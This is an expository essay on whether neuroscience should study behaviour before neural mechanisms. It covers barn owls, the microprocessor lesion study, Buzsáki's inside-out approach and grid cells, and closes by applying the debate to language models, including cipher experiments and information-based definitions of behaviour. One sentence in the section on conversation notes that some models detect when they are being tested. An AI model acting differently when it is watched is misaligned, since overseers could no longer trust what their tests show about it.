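| 146 | 73 | 90° right |

A negative number means the left-ear fibre is slower. The row of cells turns a time into a place code, in which the position of the most active cell gives the direction of the sound.

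Later experiments on barn owls largely confirmed the model, including its delay lines and coincidence detectors. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy would have produced such a rich explanation without a theory of the task. They may well be right, although nobody has tested this. However, the hypothesis that guided the search combined an analysis of the task with Jeffress's guess about what nerve fibres can do, so it went beyond a description of how owls behave. The case is therefore strong evidence for having a hypothesis about the computation before recording, but weaker evidence for doing behavioural experiments first.

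Gerbils also locate sounds from time differences, but by another method. Their brains appear to compare how strongly two broad groups of cells respond, one on each side, whereas the owl's brain relies on which cell in a row responds most. Krakauer and colleagues present this as a clear case of multiple realisability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. They argue that biologists could hardly have recognised it without knowing that both animals were solving the same problem. They are right, but watching an animal turn towards a sound does not show which method it uses, and physiologists discovered the difference by studying the circuits. A behaviour-first researcher who assumed that Jeffress's model applied to every animal with two ears would have been wrong about gerbils.

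### Parkinson's disease, electric fish and motor learning

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly (bradykinesia). They have lost cells that make dopamine, and drugs that raise dopamine partly restore their speed for a while. This identifies a cause but doesn't explain why a lack of dopamine slows movement. In 2007 Mazzoni, Hristova and Krakauer used reaching experiments to argue that the patients could control fast movements but had less implicit motivation to make them, as if they had become more averse to effort. Krakauer said in his Jim Rutt Show interview that they move slowly because at some level they want to. Another group then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whose activity rose and fell with the vigour of movement. Suppressing those cells made the mice move less vigorously. Without the human experiments, researchers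 could easily have read the mouse result as a fault in muscle control.

Weakly electric fish generate an electric field and sense objects in the dark by the distortions the objects cause in it. When two fish produce fields at the same frequency, they shift their frequencies apart to avoid jamming each other. Walter Heiligenberg traced the circuit for this response from sensory input to motor output, perhaps the most complete account of its kind for any vertebrate. Later researchers usually applied distortions across the whole fish, which the fish interprets as a signal from another fish, whereas prey distorts only a small patch of the field. After MacIver and others tracked fish catching prey and computed the sensory input the fish received, experimenters began using small, local distortions and found a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier stimuli had hidden. The jamming response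 itself supports the argument less clearly. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that its discoverers may have first observed it only as a response to an artificial stimulus, before anyone knew its function.

In motor learning, behavioural work corrected a theory that had begun with the circuit. Marr's early account of the cerebellum encouraged researchers to see adaptation, the way people adjust when something systematically disturbs their movements, as the work of one circuit that learns from errors. Careful experiments separated adaptation into several processes, including learning from errors, learning from reward and deliberate strategy, although the overall improvement can look like error learning alone. How much people rely on each process depends on the instructions and on whether they see their whole movement or only its endpoint. An experimenter who did not know this could record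 from the cerebellum during a task that people were solving largely by strategy.

In all three cases, behavioural experiments changed how researchers interpreted neural findings. But Krakauer and colleagues (2017) took part in the research behind each case, and chose the cases because they fit the argument. Such examples show that behavioural work can have this priority, but they are weak evidence that it does "in most cases".

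### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

An experiment on a computer chip seems to offer a fairer test, since engineers already know how the chip works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in nearly identical versions in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and early Atari consoles. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. From this map they had built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment, which is more complete than anything neuroscientists have for any brain.

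The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding two stored numbers. Many undergraduates learn to draw this cycle as a diagram. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to that diagram. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each.

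"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes lesioning a chip by forcing its transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether a video game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling a single transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 transistors belong to parts that do simple, general jobs such as addition, and one game happened to need them while starting up. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

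Neuroscientists often plot a tuning curve, which shows how fast a neuron fires against some property of what an animal sees, and treat a strong relation as a clue to the neuron's job. Jonas and Kording did the same for transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a spike and plotting the spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors had strong, tidy curves, as some neurons do, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness. The relation probably arose because stages of the game differed both in brightness and in what the chip was doing.

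They also tried dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units as a mixture of a few shared patterns. The method they used starts from a table $X$ of every transistor's activity over time and looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, such that

$$X \approx WH.$$

The analysis separates the chip's activity into patterns and measures how much each transistor takes part in each one. Of the six patterns for Space Invaders, some followed the chip's clock and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the chip's operation, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information.

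The remaining methods did no better. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Average activity in different regions showed brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring how regions influence one another correctly identified some connections but missed others. The analyses found plenty of structure, but none came close to revealing the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

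Krakauer and colleagues welcomed Jonas and Kording's result but objected to the behaviour they had chosen to study. In their terms, ten seconds of a game with nobody playing is a fragment of stimulus response. They predicted that analysing a complete recording of a full game would also fail without a hypothesis about what the chip had to do. They imagined an engineer who studies the shapes on the screen, the scores and the effect of the joystick, works out what the chip must provide, and only then looks for the parts that provide it. Jonas and Kording had acknowledged much of the problem. They simulated only the start-up because the simulator was too slow for real play and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for a player's input.

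Watching people play would probably not have helped much. The same processor runs all three games, and each game's program is stored outside it, so an engineer who studied Donkey Kong would learn mostly about that game. All programs share the cycle, so a better experiment would be to write many short programs that each require a single operation, run them, and compare what changes. Jonas and Kording similarly write that lesions would be far more informative if they could control exactly what code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contains them. This supports the behaviour-first side on the need for well-designed tasks and hypotheses, but it also shows that the most visible behaviour may be the wrong one to study.

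The experiment has two other limits as evidence. No second team tried to understand the same chip by starting with its behaviour, so the experiment shows that one approach failed but not that the other would succeed. Engineers also designed the chip as a hierarchy of modules. A commentary in Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that the brain may not divide up so neatly. If the brain lacks clear modules, an engineer's task analysis might fail too.

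### Krakauer's view in 2026

Nine years later Krakauer still defended this order of research, in a somewhat milder form. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he advised researchers to ask first what a behaviour achieves, then how an animal might achieve it, and only then to look for the neurons. He said that he did not want to stop work at any level, and that when two algorithms could explain a behaviour, researchers can use neural data to choose between them, as they did with owls and gerbils. This makes neural work part of finding the algorithm, whereas in the 2017 abstract behavioural work provided understanding and neural interventions tested causation.

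He compared a connectome to a library, which is very useful to someone who arrives with a question but much less useful to someone who hopes to find one by browsing. He was not fully convinced by neuroscientists who claim to get hypotheses from recurring patterns in the wiring. He said that artificial intelligence has given researchers a new kind of creature, which they can study through psychological experiments and by looking directly at its insides.

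A diagram of a few neurons can make the knee-jerk reflex clear to anyone, but he doubts that any such diagram will do the same for a person's understanding of the word "justice". If he is right, neuroscientists could study the behaviour first, find every neuron responsible, and still have no explanation in terms of neurons that anybody could follow.

His most testable claim is that neuroscience has produced few good examples of researchers who worked out a computation and its algorithm by investigating neural tissue first. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, had already defended the behaviour-first side against György Buzsáki, who wants neuroscientists to start from the brain.

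## The case for starting from the brain

György Buzsáki, who studies the hippocampus at New York University, argues in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020) that neuroscientists too often search the brain for things that philosophers named long before anyone recorded from a neuron. He wrote the essay in 2001, but a journal rejected it, and he published it unrevised with a new introduction only after expanding the argument in a book, *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019). Researchers who take the usual approach, which he calls "outside-in", start from a psychological category and look for its place in the brain. He counts Marr among the leading exponents of this approach. Buzsáki instead works "inside-out", starting from the brain's activity and asking what that activity is for.

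### Words that may match nothing in the brain

Buzsáki imagines an experiment on greed. Researchers scan people during a task meant to make them greedy, and activity changes in three brain areas. Careful controls rule out explanations such as a faster heartbeat or a change in breathing. Another laboratory can still object that the task measured stinginess or selfishness, and no scan can settle the dispute because nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as greed.

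Buzsáki thinks that most terms in the field, including "attention", "volition" and "emotion", have the same problem. Some are also used as both the thing to explain and the explanation, as when people say that "we have memory because we remember" and also that we remember because we have memory. There are also too many terms, because philosophy and psychology have supplied a nearly unlimited number of functions to assign to the cortex's dozen or so systems. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, also mapped the fashionable terms of his day onto the brain, and Buzsáki wonders whether modern maps are much less ridiculous.

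His other argument is anatomical. In the traditional picture, signals come in through the senses, the brain makes a decision, and commands go out to the muscles. Sensory signals mostly reach the cortex through the thalamus, but about nine times as many fibres run from the cortex to the thalamus as run the other way. Connections within the cortex also far outnumber those coming in from the thalamus. A theory that treats the brain mainly as responding to inputs leaves most of this wiring unexplained. However, fibre counts don't measure how strongly the fibres influence their targets, so they are better evidence against the traditional picture than for any particular replacement.

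Westlin, Theriault and colleagues, in *Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions*, raise a related worry that most brain-imaging studies share basic assumptions that may be wrong. Researchers usually blame poor methods when a link between brain and behaviour fails to replicate, but better scanners and larger samples would not correct mistaken assumptions.

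### Fifty years of theta

Buzsáki's best evidence is a dispute he took part in. When a rat explores, its hippocampus produces a regular electrical rhythm called theta, at several cycles a second. Buzsáki's mentor, Endre Grastyán, studied cats and linked theta to the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards something of interest. Other researchers proposed attention, perception or working memory. These explanations all concerned the brain's input. Then Case Vanderwolf, who studied rats, claimed that theta goes with voluntary movement, which is an output.

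Buzsáki set out to refute Vanderwolf by finding theta in motionless animals. Whenever anyone reported a case, critics replied that the animal was planning to move. Nobody could measure planning separately, so no experiment could count against the claim. After half a century and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no agreed term for the behaviour that theta accompanies.

Buzsáki later noticed that most of the proposed terms described preparatory behaviour, such as exploring. Theta was absent when animals ate, drank, groomed or slept deeply. He suggested that the rhythm is a state in which hippocampal neurons can carry out many different computations. If so, no single psychological term should fit it. This is a good example of researchers being misled by inherited categories. But the broader categories that worked better, for which Buzsáki cites a 1906 book by the physiologist Charles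 Sherrington, were also categories of behaviour. The dispute therefore shows a problem with the vocabulary used for behaviour more than with starting from behaviour.

For a better vocabulary, Buzsáki proposed recording from many neurons at once and predicting when one of them will fire in two ways, first from the animal's behaviour and then from the activity of the other neurons. The difference measures how much the behavioural description leaves out:

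$$\text{error} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{from neurons}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{from behaviour}}.$$

Suppose a rat's position predicts 60% of the variation in a cell's firing and the other neurons predict 85%. The error is 25 percentage points, and something besides position, perhaps a smell or a past experience, probably affects the cells. Two laboratories could compare such numbers without agreeing on what "attention" means. However, the number does not identify the missing factor, and part of the gap might come from shared fluctuations among the neurons that do not affect behaviour. To find out whether smell matters, researchers would have to change the smell, even if they had more complete recordings. They can already record every unit of an artificial network, yet The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that interventions there can still lead researchers to attribute a function to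 the wrong part.

In the new introduction, Buzsáki accepts that recording technology cannot save the field without theories to organise the observations. But he thinks that when a dominant theory runs into problems, alternatives often come from studying the details of the physical system it was meant to explain.

### The reply from Poeppel and Adolfi

David Poeppel, who co-wrote "Neuroscience Needs Behavior", and Federico Adolfi replied to Buzsáki in the same journal on the same day. They agree that much research linking brain and behaviour is bad, but they think Buzsáki mistakes everyday words for the best that psychology has to offer. Researchers who study speech, for example, have broken "language" down into units such as syllables and distinctive features (the properties that separate one speech sound from another) instead of searching the brain for "language" itself. Comparisons between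 languages, studies of how children learn to speak and studies of brain injury all support these units, and researchers have since recorded neural activity that corresponds to some of them.

This answers the greed example well, since it shows that psychologists can improve their own categories, but it answers the theta dispute less well, because careful experimenters worked on that for decades without improving their categories.

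Poeppel and Adolfi also object to the "epistemological primacy of the hardware". Buzsáki treats a neural measurement as evidence of something real, but accepts a psychological category only once someone finds it in the brain. Poeppel and Adolfi see no reason for this ranking. Physics and chemistry were unified only after physicists had changed some of their own basic concepts, so chemistry was not simply made to fit existing physics. Buzsáki's book instead uses an example from biology, where the discovery of DNA made the "élan vital", a supposed life force, unnecessary. Poeppel and Adolfi answer by quoting Richard Dawkins, who pointed out that biologists had worked out the main principles of genetics from external evidence long before they knew what a gene was made of.

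Poeppel and Adolfi's most important objection concerns how inside-out research starts. They return to the barn owl to compare two questions. A researcher could ask what mechanism lets the owl locate sounds in the dark, or could start with neurons in the owl's brainstem that receive signals through axons of systematically varying length and ask what those neurons are for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would describe the axons this way without already having a function in mind.

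Poeppel and Adolfi find the same pattern in Buzsáki's own work. He has described sharp wave ripples, which are brief bursts of activity in the hippocampus, in great physiological detail. He interprets them as a way of searching the past to predict possible futures. That interpretation comes from ideas about memory and planning and could not be inferred from the timing of the ripples. Poeppel and Adolfi call this an "implementation sandwich", with neural detail between two layers of psychology.

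The sandwich shows that inside-out researchers rely on background knowledge, but knowing that animals remember things and find their way around is much less than the "detailed study of the behavior" that Krakauer and colleagues require. Poeppel and Adolfi themselves say that it would be "factually incorrect" to claim that the inside-out approach does not work. They reject only the idea that it can work without psychology. Actual discoveries make it easier to judge how much psychology the approach needs.

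### Cells that respond to tilted lines

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Other researchers had found that cells in the retina respond well to small spots, so Hubel and Wiesel projected spots onto a screen, but got little response. Then one cell began firing rapidly as they slid a glass slide into the projector. It was responding to the faint moving line cast by the edge of the glass, not to the spot on the slide, and it responded only to lines at about that angle.

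Orientation-selective cells are a clear case of a discovery made without a prior analysis of behaviour. Psychologists already knew that angle matters in vision. In the 1930s they had described an illusion in which people who stare at slightly tilted lines then see upright ones as tilted the other way. But Hubel and Wiesel were not testing an explanation of this illusion, and their cats were not behaving at all. Even the basic description of such a cell, that it responds most strongly to lines at a certain angle, needs no psychological term.

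The cells' role in seeing was less clear. They might detect the edges of objects, or help to break an image down into striped patterns of different widths and angles. In 1969 Colin Blakemore and Fergus Campbell asked people to stare at a bold pattern of stripes. Afterwards, they needed more contrast to see faint stripes of a similar width and angle, but their sensitivity to very different stripes hardly changed. This was evidence that human vision also has mechanisms selective for angle, and that these mechanisms are selective for width too, which a simple edge detector would not need to be. The experiment did not explain why a visual system should analyse images in this way, and Marr found that kind of explanation missing from neurophysiology.

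### Cells that respond to places

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus that each fired mainly when the animal was in one part of the apparatus. Different cells fired in different parts, and together they covered all of it. Later experimenters could remove almost any single landmark without changing where a cell fired, as long as some others remained. The cells were evidently not responding to one particular sight or smell.

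Behavioural researchers had anticipated this discovery much more than they had Hubel and Wiesel's. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman had argued that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, partly because rats that had wandered through a maze without reward could find their way quickly once it contained food. But nobody had shown that such a map was in the hippocampus. Doctors associated that region with memory, because patients who had lost it could no longer form lasting memories of events.

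O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel adopted Tolman's term in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. According to Buzsáki, they drew their idea of absolute space, independent of where the animal is facing, from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. This is awkward for Buzsáki's argument, because one of the most successful theories to come out of recording from the hippocampus was built on concepts from psychology and philosophy, and those concepts proved useful.

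The recordings alone did not show that rats use these cells to find their way. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues trained rats to escape from a pool of cloudy water by finding a platform just below the surface. Rats with damage to the hippocampus were poor at learning where the hidden platform was, but they could swim to one they could see, so they had not lost the ability to swim or the desire to escape. The result connected the hippocampus to memory for places, though a lesion removes much more than place cells.

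Later behavioural work also changed what the cells seemed to be for. Buzsáki notes that the many experiments supporting the map theory used similar conditions. If a rat can do little except move around a box, position is the main thing its neurons could track. In 2017 Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues gave rats a joystick that changed the pitch of a sound, and rewarded them for letting go at the right pitch. Some hippocampal cells fired at particular pitches, much as place cells fire at particular places, and some cells did both. The original recordings were correct, but the new task showed that "place cell" may be too narrow a name.

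### Cells that fire in a grid

The strangest of the three discoveries came from asking where in the brain place cells get their information. Edvard Moser, May-Britt Moser and colleagues recorded from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, while rats looked for food in a large enclosure. In 2005 they reported that a single cell could fire at many locations in the enclosure, which together formed a regular triangular grid. A rat's search for food has no such pattern, so even a very detailed description of the behaviour would not have suggested the grid.

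Other researchers had already found an explanation while studying how animals get home. In 1980 Horst and Marie-Luise Mittelstaedt showed that a mother gerbil could search for her pups in the dark along a winding route and then return almost straight to the nest. She could do this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of her own movements and reversing it to get the way home. The eye-movement network also keeps a running total, but in one dimension instead of two.

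A grid could help store the running total. One cell's firing is ambiguous because the cell fires in many places, but groups of cells with different spacings can resolve the ambiguity. If one group's pattern repeats every 30 cm along a straight track and another's repeats every 40 cm, the combination repeats only every 120 cm, so together they can distinguish positions over a much longer stretch than either can alone.

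Grid cells would be useful for path integration, but this does not show that animals use them for it. In 2018 Mariana Gil and colleagues studied mice with a genetic change that disrupted the grid pattern but left several other kinds of spatial cell largely intact. The mice were worse at path integration. This is fairly direct evidence that mice use grid cells for path integration, and it depended on a behavioural test that separates path integration from steering by landmarks.

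The Mosers' discovery of grid cells owed little to behavioural research on path integration, so it counts against a general rule of postponing neural work until the behaviour is well understood. But the lattice would have been much harder to interpret without that research, which counts against an inside-out programme meant to do without inherited concepts.

### Positions in between

Some neuroscientists reject ranking one kind of evidence above the other. Yael Niv leans towards the behaviour-first side in *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021). She argues that behavioural experiments can constrain models of a mechanism more tightly than many expensive neural studies, and criticises funders and journals for putting neural data "on a pedestal". Her claim is about the value of behavioural evidence, so it would hold even if the behavioural experiment came second,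 as it did with place cells.

Interactionists want different kinds of research to inform each other, such as studies of circuits in animals and studies of human cognition. The research on Parkinson's disease fits this description, since experiments on patients led to experiments on mice. *Neuroscience of Behavior*, a recent review, similarly concludes that neither perspective is enough on its own. That conclusion is hard to deny, but it does little to help a researcher choose the next experiment.

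Ethologists study what animals do in natural conditions, traditionally by watching them and taking notes. In 2014 David Anderson and Pietro Perona proposed measuring behaviour automatically with cameras and machine learning, an approach called computational ethology. In 2019 Sandeep Robert Datta and colleagues called for combining such measurements with neural recordings. *Toward a Computational Neuroethology of Vocal Communication* attributes the field's progress to very large datasets of recorded behaviour and to programs that find structure in them. With animal calls, for instance, a program might have to identify where each unit of sound begins and ends, which units are of the same type, and what order they tend to come in.

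Datta's laboratory had already done something similar with movement. It filmed mice with a depth camera and used an algorithm to divide their movements into recurring pieces, most of them shorter than a second. Researchers can compare these pieces with neural activity moment by moment. The method partly meets Buzsáki's demand for a vocabulary that does not come from philosophy, although its categories come from the animal's movements rather than its brain.

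Krakauer and colleagues doubt that automated measurement is enough. They cite Anderson and Perona to support their complaint that neuroscientists neglect behaviour, but object to collecting behavioural data "blindly" from large numbers of animals. A program can detect a recurring movement without showing what the movement does for the animal, how it develops or why it evolved.

One example is the young zebrafish, which hunts tiny single-celled organisms. Researchers who studied freely swimming fish found that the eyes turn inwards when a fish detects prey, and during no other behaviour. Experimenters can now hold a fish still in a block of jelly, show it artificial prey on a small screen, and use the eye movement to check whether the fish takes it for prey. An algorithm might well have picked out the same eye movement from enough film. But to learn that the movement signals prey, someone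 would also have needed a reason to record where the prey was.

This objection applies to studies that measure behaviour without asking about its function, but computational ethology does not have to work that way. Daou and Caputi (2026) describe the aim of computational neuroethology, a related field, as combining ethological questions with quantitative models while preserving the interaction between an animal's nervous system, its body and its surroundings. Such a study could use an algorithm to divide up the behaviour and still ask what each piece is for.

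## What counts as a behaviour of a language model

Krakauer and colleagues count an animal's response as behaviour only if it matters in the animal's natural life. A language model has no natural life, and its output contains many regularities, so a researcher who wants to describe its behaviour before looking inside it has to decide which regularities are worth explaining.

*Machine Behaviour* (2019), by Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, was an early call for a science of what machines do. It urged social and behavioural scientists to study the algorithms that rank news, set prices or steer cars, instead of leaving this to the engineers who build them. It borrowed four questions that Tinbergen had asked about animals: what mechanism produces a behaviour, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. The paper took the function of a machine's behaviour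 to be what it does for people, such as the owners of a website. This works well for an algorithm with one job. It works less well for a language model, which has no single job and does some things, such as getting stuck repeating a phrase, that are of no use to anyone.

Language model researchers have since looked for a substitute for natural life in the predictability of a model's output, the model's training, and its conversations with people.

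### Rules that predict the output

Holtzman's group starts from prediction. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, treat a behaviour as a rule that predicts some aspect of what a model will produce. Formally, it is a function

$$\mathcal{B}: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{F}$$

from the possible inputs $\mathcal{X}$ to a set $\mathcal{F}$ of features of the output. One such function predicts, for any prompt, whether the model will end up repeating itself. The value of a behaviour is the information it gives about the output:

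$$I = H(\text{output}) - H(\text{output} \mid \mathcal{B}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

Suppose a toy model can give only four replies, "yes", "no", "oui" and "non". Half the messages it receives are in English and half in French. It always replies in the language of the message but chooses between yes and no at random. To an observer who knows nothing else, the four replies are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. An observer who knows that the model matches the language, and sees which language the message is in, has two equally likely replies left, which is 1 bit. Knowing the behaviour therefore reduces the uncertainty by 2 − 1 = 1 bit per reply. If the model matched the language only nine times in ten, the reduction would be about 0.53 bits.

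The value also depends on the messages. If 99 in 100 were in English, the observer would expect an English reply anyway, and knowing about the matching would provide only about 0.08 bits of information, even though the model had not changed. Holtzman and colleagues also consider a "mechanistic distribution", in which every possible input is equally likely, and regard it as closer to the aim of fully reverse-engineering a model. But nearly all possible inputs are gibberish, so knowing about language matching would provide almost no information. The researcher's choice of inputs therefore largely determines which behaviours matter, as natural life does for Krakauer and colleagues.

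Information alone would also reward the wrong kind of rule. If a model involves no randomness, the most informative "behaviour" is a copy of the model itself, which predicts everything and explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore look for the behaviour that minimises

$$|C(\mathcal{B})| + \alpha\, H(\text{output} \mid \mathcal{B}),$$

where $|C(\mathcal{B})|$ is the number of bits it takes to write the rule down and $\alpha$ sets how much the remaining uncertainty matters. One can think of $\alpha$ as roughly the number of replies somebody wants to predict.

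Suppose the language rule takes 40 bits to write down, and the toy model's choice between yes and no is not quite random. A list of the topics on which the model favours one answer takes another 1,000 bits and reduces the remaining uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.8. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the total is 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 for the rule alone and 1,040 + 800 = 1,840 for the rule with the list, so the list is not worth adding. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the totals are 10,040 and 9,040, so the list is worth adding.

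### The Newformer

Holtzman and colleagues support their case for studying behaviour with a thought experiment. A company releases the "Newformer", a model with a completely new architecture and no attention, which beats every transformer on most benchmarks. Nobody can afford to retrain it, and smaller versions lack its abilities. Interpretability tools that depend on attention heads would be useless on it, much as tools for recurrent networks became useless when transformers replaced those networks. But researchers could still ask whether the Newformer repeats phrases more than its training text does, or how many examples it needs to learn a new task.

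They conclude that a taxonomy of behaviours should guide the search for mechanisms. In their main example, researchers first noticed that transformers could copy text from earlier in a passage, which led to the discovery of copying heads and then induction heads. In another example, several groups working without such guidance found that the vectors inside large language models tend to point in similar directions, assumed this was a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggested that the similarity may be harmless and may even help.

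The episode with the vectors is good evidence that an internal pattern can be hard to interpret when nobody knows how it affects the output. The Newformer supports the more modest claim that descriptions of behaviour outlast particular architectures, which doesn't mean researchers need those descriptions first. The definition also includes trivial behaviours. Whether a reply contains an even number of letters is a feature of the output, so a rule that predicted it would count as a behaviour, though probably not one anybody would want to explain.

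### What training should produce

Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds each year and does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on buried food. Someone who knew how the two birds feed could have predicted this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. They used GPT-4's training on internet text to predict effects including its trouble with counting to 29.

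Their argument uses Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output satisfies

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. A cipher has only one correct decoding, so the second factor should make no difference. But a network rarely learns the fit perfectly, and the remaining uncertainty can bias its output towards common text.

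In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model that reads "bjy" treats it as nine times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own", but "own" is a thousand times as likely as "owl" to follow "a bridge of their". The model should then favour "own" by 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1. GPT-4 did make this mistake, ending its answer in "own" when the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's mistakes should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

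They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. To test this, they asked GPT-4 to decode messages written in shift ciphers, telling it which shift each message used and showing it one worked example. They tested all 25 possible shifts, and accuracy was below 3% on every shift except three.

| Shift | How people use it | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
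| 1 | The simplest illustration of a cipher | 82% |
| 2 | Rarely | 2% |
| 3 | Julius Caesar's cipher | 76% |
| 13 | Hiding spoilers in online forums | 51% |

A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 1 or 3, so difficulty cannot explain the result. Frequency explains most of it, but GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents.

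On this approach, a regularity is worth studying because training explains it, whether or not it is useful. McCoy and colleagues compare such regularities to human back pain, which biologists trace partly to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs. Krakauer and colleagues also require a behaviour to help the animal live, which back pain does not do.

### Ciphers and reasoning models

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in a hidden chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than the older models on many tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% when the answer was probable text to 47% when it was improbable.

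The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but it came back on harder versions of the tasks. For instance, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Some differences also appeared in the length of its hidden reasoning but not in its accuracy. It scored almost 100% at forming acronyms from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens on the second letters, which people rarely use.

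McCoy and colleagues consider these results consistent with their approach. Training on reasoning would explain the improvement, and training on text would explain the remaining sensitivity to probability. But they had thought o1 might turn out either way, so the result was not a severe test of the approach. The approach seems better at predicting which of two tasks a model will do worse on than how large the gap will be. It also becomes harder to apply when companies add training they do not fully describe.

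Tests of later models used different ciphers, so they offer only indirect evidence. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.91 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 9.86, and no model reached 50. In *Rashid* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.1 text in ciphers they had designed to be very hard to break. The original text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, but the model consistently guessed English. A bias towards common text would produce this, though English is also a sensible guess for a model that cannot break the cipher.

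### Moves in a conversation

Most people encounter language models by talking to them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, therefore treat conversation, broadly understood, as a model's environment, and its behaviour as the moves it makes there, such as asserting something, asking a question, producing an image or using a tool. They argue that insofar as language models are selected for anything, they are selected for handling conversations well, which gives conversation something like the role that survival has for an animal.

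They call for "ecologically sensitive behavioral analysis", which means testing models across many kinds of conversation. A researcher can vary the conversation along four dimensions:

- The model's weights and its standing instructions, for example by fine-tuning it on different text.
- The prompt, including its purpose, its wording and the order of its parts.
- The tools available to the model, such as a search engine or an email program.
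- The context window, which holds the earlier part of the conversation and anything else the model has read.

An experiment by Geng and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede describe, shows why the context window matters. The experimenters asked models questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models then chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated an issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. A tester who only asked the question at the start of a new conversation would have missed these shifts.

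Ecological validity is the degree to which a test resembles the conditions in which a behaviour naturally occurs. If those conditions are conversations, the cipher experiments have little of it, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot to decode a cipher. They are useful for much the same reason as visual illusions, which expose a process that normally goes unnoticed. Ecological validity matters more when the aim is to predict how a model will behave in use.

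Studying a language model without observer effects may be harder than it looks. Holtzman and colleagues list the absence of these effects among the advantages of studying models, because a model cannot distinguish between identical inputs sent for different reasons. But test inputs are rarely identical to those in ordinary use, and some models detect when they are being tested.

### Believing and accepting

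Friedman and Duede use the idea of belief to argue that internal methods are not enough. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a model often train a probe on its activations for sentences labelled true or false, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican". On one philosophical account, a representation found by the probe would be a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other representations, appears across many subjects and affects what the model writes.

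Friedman and Duede object that it might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A climber with a long drop below her may believe her rope is sound but act on the assumption that it is frayed. Her acceptance guides her actions and has to fit with her other plans, so it could pass the same tests as a belief. Changing her circumstances can tell the two apart, since new evidence about the rope should change what she believes, while a shorter drop should change only what she accepts. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences involves neither kind of change.

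This is a good objection to the usual experiments, but it does not show that probes could never make the distinction. A researcher could vary the stakes and the evidence in prompts containing the same claim, and see which changes the probe's reading. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that someone might design a suitable dataset, though they think doing so would be a research project in itself. Behavioural evidence has a similar problem. Someone who turns down a bet when the stakes rise may have changed her mind about the odds, or may have become more cautious.

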